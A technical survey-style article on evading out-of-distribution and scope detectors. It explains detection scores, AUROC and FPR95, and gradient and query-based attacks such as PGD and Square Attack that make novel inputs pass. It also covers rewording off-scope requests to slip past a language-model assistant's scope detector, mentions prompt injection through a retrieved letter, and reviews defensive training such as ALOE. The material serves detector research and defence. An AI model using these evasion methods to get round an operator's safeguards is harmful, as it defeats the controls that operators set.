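# Adversarial evasion of out-of-distribution and scope detectors

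## Novelty detectors, scope detectors and what it means to evade them

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector works alongside a machine-learning model and flags inputs unlike the model's training data. A scope detector turns away requests outside the job for which an operator deployed the model. For example, a bank's customer assistant should explain a transfer fee but decline to write a sonnet. Operators want OOD detectors because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence on unfamiliar inputs. They want scope detectors because a general-purpose language model will otherwise answer almost any request.

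Both kinds of detector make mistakes even on inputs that nobody has tampered with. In evasion, someone deliberately alters an input so that the detector accepts it, while keeping whatever made it worth rejecting. For images, attackers usually change the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. For text, they usually reword an off-scope question to place it in an in-scope setting.

### From an input to a score to a decision

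An image classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes produces ten numbers for each input $x$, called logits, one per class, and picks the class with the largest logit. A detector computes one more number, the detection score $S(x)$, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) uses the convention that a higher score means a more familiar input. An input with $S(x) \ge \tau$ counts as in-distribution, meaning the kind of input the training data covered, and an input with a lower score counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). The operator decides how the system responds to a low score, for example with a warning, a handover to a person or a refusal.

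Engineers normally set the threshold using familiar data alone, because it is hard to collect novel inputs in advance. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, choose it so that a high fraction of in-distribution inputs pass. This fixes the rate of false refusals (familiar inputs turned away) but not the rate of false acceptances (novel inputs let through), which an evader tries to raise.

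The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. The softmax function turns the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities,

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)}},$$

and Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, took the largest of these probabilities as the score. Read as a probability, it is badly misleading. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence came out at 91%. Read as a ranking, it does much better, because real digits mostly got higher confidence still: a random digit outscored a random noise image about 90% of the time.

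Liu and colleagues replaced confidence with an energy score, which keeps information that softmax throws away. With the sign flipped so that higher means more familiar, it is

$$-E(x) = T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T},$$

where $T$ is a temperature, usually 1. Suppose a three-class network gives one input the logits (10, 2, 1) and another the logits (5, −3, −4). The gaps between the logits are identical, so softmax confidence is 99.95% for both. The energy scores are about 10 and about 5. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this sort, from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image and a picture of a house number got softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The explanation they offer is that ordinary classifier training already pushes energy down on the training data, so the overall size of the logits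 carries a trace of familiarity.

*TriScore* (2026) still uses the formula, but subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy, because some classes receive larger logits on familiar data whatever the input.

A different family of scores measures distance. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, published in 2018, takes the activations inside the network, $f_\ell(x)$ at layer $\ell$, and finds the nearest class mean $\hat\mu_{\ell,c}$:

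$$M_\ell(x) = \max_c \; -\big(f_\ell(x)-\hat\mu_{\ell,c}\big)^\top \hat\Sigma_\ell^{-1} \big(f_\ell(x)-\hat\mu_{\ell,c}\big).$$

This is the negative Mahalanobis distance. The matrix $\hat\Sigma_\ell$ measures how much the training data vary in each direction, so a deviation counts for more where familiar inputs hardly vary. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, the detector first moves each test input slightly along the gradient toward the nearest class. An evader does much the same thing in more steps, but to get past the detector. Softmax, energy and distance scores all depend on the input through the network, and anyone with its weights can compute the gradients.

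### AUROC and FPR95, with small numbers

Two measures of detector quality recur throughout this literature. They can give conflicting results, so it helps to calculate both by hand once. Suppose a test set holds 20 familiar inputs, which score 3 and every whole number from 6 to 24, and 5 novel inputs, which score 1, 2, 4, 6.5 and 9.5.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores above a random OOD input. With 20 in-distribution inputs and 5 OOD inputs, there are 100 pairs to compare. All 20 in-distribution inputs score above the OOD inputs at 1 and 2, 19 score above the one at 4, 18 above the one at 6.5 and 15 above the one at 9.5. The in-distribution input therefore scores higher in 92 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 92%. Guessing would give 50%, and a fully reversed ranking would give 0%.

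FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. "Positive" here means familiar, so a false positive is a novel input that the detector accepts. A threshold of 6 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar inputs, or 95%. It also accepts two of the five novel inputs, those at 6.5 and 9.5, so FPR95 is 40%. Raising the threshold to 10 would reject all five novel inputs, but also a quarter of the familiar ones.

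So a detector with an AUROC of 92% can accept two out of five novel inputs. Real detectors can also combine a high AUROC with a high FPR95. Liu and colleagues report that on the CIFAR-10 network, averaged over six OOD datasets, switching from softmax to energy cut FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01%, while AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On one of the six, a set of texture photographs, energy had a better FPR95 than softmax but a worse AUROC.

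An evader widens the gap between FPR95 and AUROC. If someone alters the three rejected inputs in the toy example just enough to score 6.2 each, all five novel inputs pass the threshold and FPR95 is 100%. Yet AUROC falls only to 87%, which would look respectable in a results table. If the attacker instead pushes all five scores above 24, AUROC drops to 0%. Strong test attacks aim for the second outcome, but in practice an evader needs only the first.

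Neither measure accounts for how often novel inputs occur. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when the two classes differ greatly in frequency. If one input in a thousand is novel, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs rejects about fifty familiar inputs for every novel one. Operators deal with these false rejections every day, which is a reason to expect looser thresholds in deployment than in papers.

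### Near-OOD and far-OOD

A detector's performance depends heavily on which novel inputs it receives. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark that standardised these comparisons, sorts its test sets into two groups. Near-OOD sets contain new classes of object in pictures that otherwise resemble the known data. Far-OOD sets also differ obviously in style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which contain small photographs of other things. The far-OOD sets include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) still uses the same split.

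The two ingredients are called semantic shift, where new classes appear, and covariate shift, where the appearance of the input changes. Far-OOD inputs are typically easier to catch, but not always. In one test by Stoica and colleagues, a detector for the CIFAR-10 network reached an AUROC of about 83% against CIFAR-100 (near-OOD) but only 76% against house numbers (far-OOD). An input that looks far from the training data to a person may not be far from it in the network's features.

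In text, too, inputs are easier to detect when they differ more from the training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on *Wall Street Journal* articles, then used its confidence to distinguish those articles from other writing. The AUROC was 80% for tweets but only 61% for weblogs, which are closer in style to newspaper articles. Guessing would give 50%.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should react to changes of appearance at all. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that some researchers think a good model should cope with every covariate shift, and that detectors should look only for new classes. The paper argues that some changes of appearance make the original task ill-posed even though the classes are the same, and that a detector should reject those inputs. It acknowledges that there is no agreed way to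 tell which changes these are. This position seems right, and it means that accepting a shifted input is not by itself evidence that a detector failed, because the model may still be able to do its task on that input.

### Novelty is relative to data, scope to a policy

An OOD detector tests whether an input resembles the training data, but whether a request is in scope depends on what the operator has decided the system is for. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. Let $Q$ be the set of all possible queries and $D_{rel}$ the subset relevant to the deployment. A scoped model answers every query in $D_{rel}$ and rejects every query outside it. The definition doesn't depend on whether a query resembles the training data, so an operator can move a query type into or out of $D_{rel}$ by editing a policy document, without changing that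 data.

Four requests to a bank's assistant show how being novel differs from being out of scope. The assistant in this example is a general language model trained on a great deal of ordinary text.

| Request | Familiar to the model? | In scope? | Likely result of a novelty check | Right decision on scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I move money from savings to my current account?" | Yes | Yes | Accept | Accept |
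| "plastic's gone walkabout, ice it sharpish" | Less so | Yes | May refuse | Accept |
| "Solve 3x + 7 = 22" | Yes | No | Accept | Refuse |
| A puzzle in a notation that its author has just invented | No | No | Refuse | Refuse |

A novelty detector and a scope detector agree on the transfer question and the invented puzzle, so a test made only of such cases could not tell them apart. The lost bank card and the school algebra distinguish them. A novelty detector may reject the customer's message about the lost card only because it uses slang, and it accepts the algebra because linear equations are very common in a language model's training data.

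The table depends on which model's training data one means. The algebra is novel to a small classifier trained only on banking questions. Many deployed systems treat inputs unlike their training examples as out of scope, although novelty and being out of scope overlap only loosely.

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, tested how well a novelty score works as a scope detector. Their dataset holds 22,500 short queries of 150 supported kinds, from checking a balance to changing the language of the device, and 1,200 queries that match none of the 150. The off-scope queries, such as "How are my sports teams doing", come from the same sort of crowd workers and resemble the supported ones in style and often in topic. Odd wording doesn't reliably mark a query as off-scope, since one supported request reads "nuke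 all items on my todo list". Larson and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise the 150 kinds. They then used Hendrycks and Gimpel's novelty score to detect scope, rejecting any query on which BERT's confidence fell below a threshold. BERT recognised the supported queries with 96.2% accuracy but caught only 52.3% of the off-scope ones, even though nobody in the experiment was trying to evade detection.

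The distinction between novelty and scope does not depend on model quality, so it still applies to current language models, which interpret such queries far better than the old classifiers in that study. More inputs are familiar to a better model, which if anything makes familiarity a worse proxy for scope.

A scope detector may be a separate classifier placed in front of the model, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations), or the model itself, instructed to refuse everything outside its subject. Yunis and colleagues also require the system to keep answering in-scope queries well, which a plain classifier does not have to do. Without this requirement, a model could avoid all false acceptances by refusing every query, which would make it useless.

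### Mimicry and the spam game

Research on evasion predates both kinds of detector in their present form. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, examined software that watches a computer for break-ins. Such a system is in effect a novelty detector. It learns which short runs of system calls (a program's requests to the operating system) a healthy program makes, and raises an alarm at runs it has not seen before. Wagner and Soto wrote $A$ for the set of call sequences that raise no alarm and $M$ for the set that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack is possible exactly when the sets overlap ($A \cap M \neq \emptyset$), and the attacker can enlarge $M$ by padding the harmful sequence with calls that have no effect. They tried this on an off-the-shelf attack against a file server guarded by a system named pH. At first the overlap was empty,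 because three of the calls in the attack never appeared in accepted behaviour. They dropped those calls, accepted a slightly different harm, and after a few hours of searching found a sequence with no mismatches. They checked it against the learned record but did not build a working exploit, so the result concerns the detector only. Showing that the original attack could not pass would therefore have told a defender very little, because the attacker could switch to a different goal that was nearly as good.

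*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game in which the filter is penalized for its errors and the spammer for each change to a message. The spammer will not edit an email so much that it no longer helps sell the product. The main test set had 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, and a standard word-counting filter missed 94 of the spam messages. It missed all 481 when the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words typical of legitimate mail, and 408 when the spammer could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms. A filter that anticipated and adjusted for the spammer's best moves missed 93 with added words and 164 with synonyms. This result rests on the generous assumption that each player knows the other's penalties and methods. When the two sides took turns in the word-adding game, they never reached an equilibrium,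 and the filter's performance alternated between two levels as words lost and regained their association with legitimate mail.

### Aim, knowledge and limit

Wagner and Soto's condition applies almost unchanged to out-of-distribution and scope detectors. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the detector accepts and $M$ the set of inputs that still serve the attacker's purpose. An attack succeeds if the attacker finds an input in both sets. To state an evasion problem precisely, one has to specify what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows about $A$, and which inputs $M$ contains.

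An attacker usually wants a false acceptance, and so looks for a small change $\delta$ that maximises $S(x + \delta)$ for a novel input $x$. An attacker can also cause a false refusal by minimising the score of a familiar input until the detector rejects it. The purpose might be to shut out a particular customer, or to cause so many false alarms that the operator loosens the threshold. Most research on evasion concerns false acceptance, and for scope detectors it is nearly the only aim that matters, since a person who types a question generally wants an answer.

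Both aims differ from that of the better-known kind of adversarial example, in which a small change to a picture makes a classifier mistake one known class for another. *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of the field by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), distinguishes the two kinds of attack by their target. The familiar attack targets the main classifier and uses the gradient of the classification loss, while an attack on OOD detection targets the detector and uses the gradient of the detection score. A network hardened against the first kind may still be vulnerable to the second, because its training did not cover inputs from outside the known classes.

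An attacker may know everything about a detector or very little. One with full access has the weights and can compute how each pixel affects the score. Projected gradient descent, the standard test attack, uses this information to change the input in repeated small steps that move the score the way the attacker wants. An attacker without this access can only send inputs and see the detector's answers. Wagner and Soto assumed full knowledge because, they argued, the source code of any popular detector will leak, and its record of normal behaviour looks much the same from one machine to the next. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. They studied how an attacker might learn enough about a classifier to defeat it, and gave efficient methods for simple linear classifiers.

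Claims of safety should assume an attacker with full access, because a defence that survives such an attacker will also survive a weaker one. The weaker assumption is more realistic for estimating what will happen to a bank's assistant next month. The attacker there has only a text box and no access to the weights, but can read each refusal and try again. An attack that someone designs around a particular defence, or adjusts to its responses, is called an adaptive attack, and a patient attacker can carry one out through a text box alone.

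Without a limit on the attacker, the problem would be trivial, because anyone could "evade" an OOD detector by replacing the novel image with a familiar one. For images, the limit is a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ that caps the size of the change $\delta$, so that $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. With $p = \infty$, the cap applies to every pixel separately. A common budget is 8/255, which lets each pixel's brightness change by at most 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the range. Other choices of $p$ cap the total change instead. A program can check any of these limits exactly, which is why researchers can prove theorems about them.

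Text has no equivalent measure, because the size of an edit doesn't show how much the meaning has changed. Inserting the word "not" reverses a request, while adding three paragraphs about a mortgage may leave the underlying question unchanged. A rewritten request is an off-scope request in in-scope framing that still asks for the same thing, and the answer must remain useful to the person who wanted it. Dalvi's spammer faced the same constraint, since the message still had to work as an advertisement. Someone has to judge whether a rewriting meets this constraint, so figures for evasion by rewriting are less firm than figures for evasion by changing pixels.

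### Failures that are not evasion

Detectors also miss inputs because the world changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then deployed at night. It also describes concept shift, where new knowledge changes what a label means. These changes can be large and can do serious damage, but they don't depend on the detector. Dalvi and colleagues criticized the learning methods of their day for allowing the source of the data to drift over time but not allowing the drift to depend on the classifier, as it always does in evasion.

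An honest borderline question is harder to separate, since it can match an evader's request word for word. Larson and colleagues point out that most users do not know exactly what a system supports, so off-scope questions are inevitable. Experts also have trouble judging the boundary. When Larson and colleagues gave crowd workers prompts meant to produce off-scope queries, only about 69% of the results were off-scope. A customer might ask the bank's assistant how compound interest works because she is thinking about both her savings account and her child's homework. She is not evading anything, but the detector has only the text, so an operator who wants to serve her will have to accept some requests from evaders who have learned to phrase theirs the same way.

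Whether a request is harmful is also separate from whether it is in scope. A bank's assistant might be asked for help with school algebra, which is harmless but out of scope, or how to disguise the origin of a large cash deposit, which is harmful but about banking. Yunis and colleagues note that in safety training the set of requests to refuse is much smaller than the set to accept, while in scoping it is much larger. A safety filter has to recognise a fairly short list of harmful things, but a scope detector has to recognise the few things it should allow and refuse everything else, most of which no one will have thought of in advance.

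In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in text that the model retrieves. For example, a customer asks the assistant to summarise a letter, and the letter contains a line telling the assistant to do something else. The customer's request may be honest and in scope, and a detector that reads only the customer's message would be right to accept it. The remedy is to stop the model from treating the retrieved text as orders. When a user rewrites their own request to evade the detector, everything the detector needs to see is already in the message.

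## How small perturbations make novel inputs look familiar

Suppose an attacker has a picture $x$ that the detector ought to reject, such as a house number sent to a network trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the detection score most while staying within the budget:

$$\max_{\delta}\; S(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

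Here $n$ is the number of brightness values in the picture, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The second condition keeps every value within the valid range for a picture.

An evader does not have to push the detector's score as far as possible. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) counts an attack as successful once the score crosses the threshold. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives two driving examples. In a false acceptance, the detector accepts a slightly altered mailbox and the classifier mistakes it for a stop sign. In a false refusal, the detector rejects a slightly altered stop sign and the car fails to act on it.

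### Projected gradient descent

A network's score is a complicated function of thousands of numbers, so the attacker has to search. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random change inside the budget and repeats one update:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x S(x+\delta_t))\big).$$

The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x S$ shows, for each brightness value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the score. The attacker uses only this sign and moves every value by the same step $\alpha$ in the direction that should raise the score. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any value that has left the budget or the valid range to the nearest limit. Take a pixel with brightness 100 out of 255, a step of 2 and a budget of 8. If brightening it keeps raising the score, its value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection holds it there. To make a familiar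 input look novel, the attacker replaces the plus sign with a minus.

The attacker needs only the sign of each gradient component because the budget limits each input value separately. For small changes, $S(x+\delta) \approx S(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g$ is the gradient. Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ is as large as the budget allows and has the same sign as $g_i$, however small $g_i$ is. A single full step would be enough if the score were linear, but it isn't, so the attacker takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

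The gradient of the energy score with $T = 1$ is $\sum_i p_i \nabla f_i$, the average of the logit gradients weighted by the softmax probabilities $p_i$. The gradient of the log softmax confidence in the leading class $y$ is $\nabla f_y - \sum_i p_i \nabla f_i$. An attacker who follows the first gradient mostly increases the leading logit, while one who follows the second widens the gap between it and the other logits.

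A failed PGD attack doesn't prove that a detector is safe. Chen and colleagues point out that finding the exact error under attack would require checking every permitted change, so a search like PGD gives only a lower bound on that error.

### Why direction matters more than size

A perturbation of 8/255 is hard to see, and random noise of that size has little effect on most detectors. The difference between random noise and an adversarial perturbation is easy to calculate for a linear score $S(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$ when every $x_i$ changes by $\epsilon$, either up or down.

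If the signs are chosen independently and uniformly at random, most of the effects cancel, and the change in the score has mean zero and standard deviation $\epsilon\|w\|_2 = \epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. If the attacker matches each sign to that of its weight, nothing cancels and the score rises by $\epsilon\|w\|_1 = \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$.

Now let the weights be Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $\|w\|_2 \approx \sigma\sqrt{n}$. The average size of a weight is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$, so $\|w\|_1 \approx 0.8\,\sigma n$. The ratio is

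$$\frac{\epsilon\|w\|_1}{\epsilon\|w\|_2} \approx 0.8\sqrt{n},$$

which is about 44 for a CIFAR image. To match what 8 brightness steps achieve in the worst direction, random noise would typically need about 350 steps, and a pixel only has 255. The ratio also grows with the picture. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels it is about 310.

An attacker can also get many of the signs wrong and still produce a large shift. If each sign is right with probability $p$, the expected shift is $(2p-1)\,\epsilon\|w\|_1$. With 60% of the signs right, the attacker gets a fifth of the maximum shift, which on a CIFAR image is almost nine times the typical effect of noise. So a rough estimate of the gradient, perhaps from a different network, may be enough.

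The comparison also holds in experiments on real networks, which aren't linear. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, attacked detectors built on CLIP, a family of networks trained on images and their captions. They tried to make photographs of pets look novel to a system that sorts pets by breed. Random noise at 16/255 had very little effect on the detectors, while directed changes half that size severely degraded every model they tested.

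### Why ordinary training leaves room for this

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its average loss on the training examples. If those examples include no images of house numbers, the loss has no term for such images, so two networks can be equally good at their ten classes and still give the same house number very different scores. Liu and colleagues' explanation of the energy score covers only the training data. It gives no reason for the score to stay low on other inputs or on slightly altered versions of them.

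Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so the whole network is piecewise linear. If an input is scaled up far beyond the training data, the network eventually stays within a single linear piece. The gaps between logits then grow in proportion to the distance, and softmax confidence approaches 100% unless the leading logits grow at exactly the same rate. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf studied this far-away confidence in 2019, and Chen and colleagues list their work among the earlier worst-case studies of OOD detection. The argument shows that high confidence can't be taken as a sign that an input lies near the training data, but it doesn't explain why an 8/255 attack succeeds, because the limits on pixel values stop an attacker from going that far.

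Before researchers began attacking detectors, they already knew that neural networks could make confident mistakes on meaningless images. Stoica and colleagues trace the overconfidence problem to *Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015), which described high-confidence predictions for images that people could not recognise.

Inkawhich and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a detector, which scored each image by how well it matched the best-fitting class name. They started from random noise and took 500 PGD-style steps to bring CLIP's internal representation of the image close to its representation of a class name. The attacker needed the name of one class but no pictures of it. The finished images had some visible structure, but nobody would mistake them for photographs. When the attacker had full access to the network, the images still outscored real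 photographs almost every time, with an AUROC of 0.2% on the pet task and 0% on a task with 20 kinds of object.

### What undefended detectors score under attack

Stoica and colleagues measured how well common detection scores withstand attack, mainly as a baseline for their own defence, which smooths a score by averaging out noise. They attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 40 steps of PGD and averaged the results over six OOD datasets. They tested softmax confidence, energy and fDBD, which estimates how far an input lies from the boundaries between classes and treats inputs close to a boundary as novel. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

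| Score | What the attack does | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Raises novel inputs | 57.81 | 25.06 | 3.76 |
| Softmax confidence | Lowers familiar inputs | 68.44 | 48.73 | 27.89 |
| Energy | Raises novel inputs | 55.20 | 22.85 | 3.24 |
| Energy | Lowers familiar inputs | 72.34 | 51.22 | 20.79 |
| fDBD | Raises novel inputs | 69.51 | 43.52 | 17.86 |
| fDBD | Lowers familiar inputs | 76.23 | 58.89 | 35.54 |

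With perturbations of 2/255, score-raising attacks leave the softmax and energy detectors barely better than guessing. At 8/255, the attacks almost completely reverse the ranking. With softmax, a randomly chosen perturbed novel input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one about 96% of the time, so the detector still separates the two groups very well but usually gives the novel inputs higher scores.

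Reversing the rule to reject high scores would turn away ordinary familiar inputs and let in every unaltered novel input. Rejecting only implausibly high scores wouldn't help much either, because PGD pushes scores that high only when the tester lets it run to the end. An evader who knows about the ceiling can stop as soon as the score looks ordinary.

The operator's threshold fails well before novel inputs start to score as more familiar than in-distribution ones. With a perturbation of 2/255, or two brightness steps, softmax still has an AUROC of 57.81%, but it accepts 92.59% of novel inputs at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs (FPR95). A softmax detector for CIFAR-10 is poor even without the attack, accepting roughly half of novel inputs at that threshold, and the attack makes it nearly useless.

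On CIFAR-10, raising the scores of novel inputs does more damage than lowering those of familiar ones for all three scoring methods, as one would expect if training restrains scores only near the training data. The order reverses for the energy score on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, where lowering the scores of familiar inputs left an AUROC of 2.11%, compared with 5.23% for raising those of novel inputs. The CIFAR-10 figures are therefore not good evidence that familiar inputs are safe.

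Chen and colleagues had found even faster collapses in 2020. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 91.61% to 10.34% with a budget of just 1/255 and ten steps. They perturbed both kinds of input, lowering the scores of familiar inputs and raising those of novel ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that this in effect doubles the budget. Doubling can't explain the whole difference, since perturbing only the novel inputs with a budget of 2/255 left softmax's AUROC at 57.81% in the later tests. The two groups also used different network designs and different sets of novel images. Figures from separate papers therefore shouldn't be ranked together, even when the dataset and score have the same names.

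In the same experiments, good performance without an attacker did not protect detectors under attack. A network trained with outlier exposure, which also showed it sample images from outside its ten classes, had a low FPR95 of 4.47% without an attack but accepted 99.99% of novel inputs under attack. The Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 rose from 31.01% to 89.75%.

Traffic signs were a partial exception. On a set of German road signs, softmax still had an AUROC of 73.27% under the 1/255 attack, down from 98.45%. But its FPR95 rose from 1.13% to 97.59%, so a car relying on that threshold would have had almost no protection.

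### How much an attacker needs to know

All of these attacks assume access to the network's weights. Many operators keep the weights private, or show users only the final decision. How much that helps depends on what they hide.

Hiding the formula for the score seems to help little if the attacker has the network. *TriScore* reports an attack on its own detector that also tries to make the classifier choose the wrong class. An attack on the classifier alone left between 16% and 77% of inputs both misclassified and undetected, depending on the network. When the attack also targeted the detector, with the best balance between the two aims, the range rose to between 86% and 99%. At least 99% of the same images also got past each of several detectors that the attack had not targeted, including those based on softmax and energy scores. All these scores are computed from the same network, so an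 image that looks familiar under one is likely to look familiar under the others.

Some detectors have no useful gradient. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Khan and Krawczyk (2025) examined a detector for manufacturing defects that stores patches from a few pictures of defect-free products and compares each patch of a new picture with the nearest stored patch. The nearest patch can change abruptly as the picture changes, so the gradient is too noisy for PGD. They therefore trained a small network on 50 pictures of defect-free products to predict the distances, and used its gradient instead. With four stored pictures and a budget of 8/255, AUROC on MVTec-AD, a standard set of industrial photographs, fell from 97.5% to 25.8%.

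This test favored the attacker, who perturbed images of both defect-free and defective products. The attacker also knew where the defects were and which network extracted the features. But that network was DINOv2, which anyone can download, and many real systems also extract features with public models.

An attacker who doesn't know which model a system uses can guess. Inkawhich and colleagues observed that a few models accounted for most downloads of their kind. To test the effect of a wrong guess, they made noise images using two CLIP networks and sent them to a third. AUROC was 79.6% on the pet task and 71.6% on the object task, compared with nearly zero when the attacker had full access. The third network's detector still accepted 69.4% and 82.6% of the images, respectively. In their tests on familiar photographs, a wrong guess roughly doubled the perturbation budget needed for the same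 effect. Attacks built on several models at once transferred better than attacks built on one. The linear calculation suggests that attacks can transfer because only somewhat more than half of the signs need to match between the two networks.

#### Attacks that only send queries

An attacker with no model can still send pictures to the target and observe its outputs. Square Attack, a standard method, changes a randomly chosen square of the picture by the maximum allowed amount, checks whether the model's output has moved in the desired direction, and repeats with gradually smaller squares. It needs to see a numerical score. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the best attacks on classifiers that reveal scores need dozens of queries per picture, while attacks that see only the chosen label need thousands.

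Given enough queries, an attacker who sees only labels may do as well as one who sees probabilities. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) compared several attacks on one image classifier at 16/255. RayS, which uses only labels, reduced the classifier's robustness to 0.498, and Square Attack, which uses probabilities, reduced it to 0.500. An OOD detector that only accepts or rejects inputs is like a classifier that reveals only labels. Hiding the detector's score can make each evasion slower and easier to notice, but operators shouldn't count on it to prevent evasion.

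These two papers deal with classifiers, and the evidence on OOD detectors is thinner. *RODEO* (2025) tested a detector trained to resist attack. On handwritten digits, the detector's performance fell from 99.4% to 98.6% under a black-box attack and to 94.6% under PGD with full access. On pictures of clothing, it fell from 95.6% to 94.3% and 87.2%, respectively. Stoica and colleagues report that black-box attacks could not reliably degrade their smoothed score within 8/255, though they give no figures. Both results concern defended detectors. Black-box attacks have far more room for error against an undefended detector, which PGD can ruin at 2/255.

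#### Attacks through a camera

An attacker in the physical world can't set pixel values directly. Lyons Keenan and colleagues imagine someone altering a self-driving car's video feed so that fog on the road looks familiar and the car fails to slow down. The example shows the danger, but an attacker who controls the feed would have little need for a subtle perturbation, since they could replace the feed with footage of a clear road.

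Printed attacks are a more natural threat. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes earlier work in which adversarial pictures still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed. More recent attacks often use a patch, a small printed area whose colours the attacker can change almost without limit while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimise such patches against several models at once and under simulated changes of viewpoint, so that the patches also work on models the attacker has never seen.

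Those attacks target object detectors, which find cars and pedestrians in a scene, and a patch that hides a pedestrian does not necessarily make a strange scene look familiar. Khan and Krawczyk leave physical changes to their detector for future work. For now, the measured collapses apply most directly to attacks by people who submit image files, since they control every pixel the detector receives.

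## Training detectors on perturbed outliers

Adversarial training, the standard way to harden a classifier, runs PGD against the current network at each training step and trains the network on the altered images with their correct labels. This is harder to do for a detector, because an evader starts from novel inputs and the training set contains none. Outlier exposure adds some, but a network trained only on unaltered outliers still accepts nearly all altered ones. The obvious fix is to perturb the outliers during training too.

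### ALOE's two-part objective

Chen and colleagues proposed this repair in the same 2020 paper that documented the collapses at 1/255. They called it ALOE, for adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure. It trains the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{out}} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_\theta(i\mid x+\delta)\Big].$$

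The first term is ordinary adversarial training. For each familiar image, PGD searches for the change that most reduces the probability of the correct class $y$, and training then raises that probability. The second term applies to outliers, which have no correct class, so the network should spread its probability evenly over all $K$ classes. For these, PGD searches for the change that moves the output furthest from an even spread.

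With ten classes, the second bracket is lowest, at $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, when the probability is spread evenly. If a perturbation raises one class to 99% and the other nine share the remaining 1% equally, the bracket rises to about 6.12. Training therefore penalizes the model most for the outliers that an attack can make look most familiar. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 in all the experiments.

Chen and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures, and removed every picture that also appears in CIFAR. They trained several versions of the same network on CIFAR-10, which shows what each component contributes. The attack perturbs both familiar and novel test images by up to 1/255. The figures are percentages.

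| Training | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack | FPR95, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain outliers | 98.54 | 25.13 | 99.99 |
| Perturbed familiar images, no outliers | 87.23 | 66.73 | 98.44 |
| Perturbed familiar images, plain outliers (AOE) | 97.76 | 78.39 | 88.91 |
| Perturbed familiar images, perturbed outliers (ALOE) | 98.34 | 91.26 | 53.99 |
| ALOE with the ODIN score | 98.55 | 92.69 | 41.59 |

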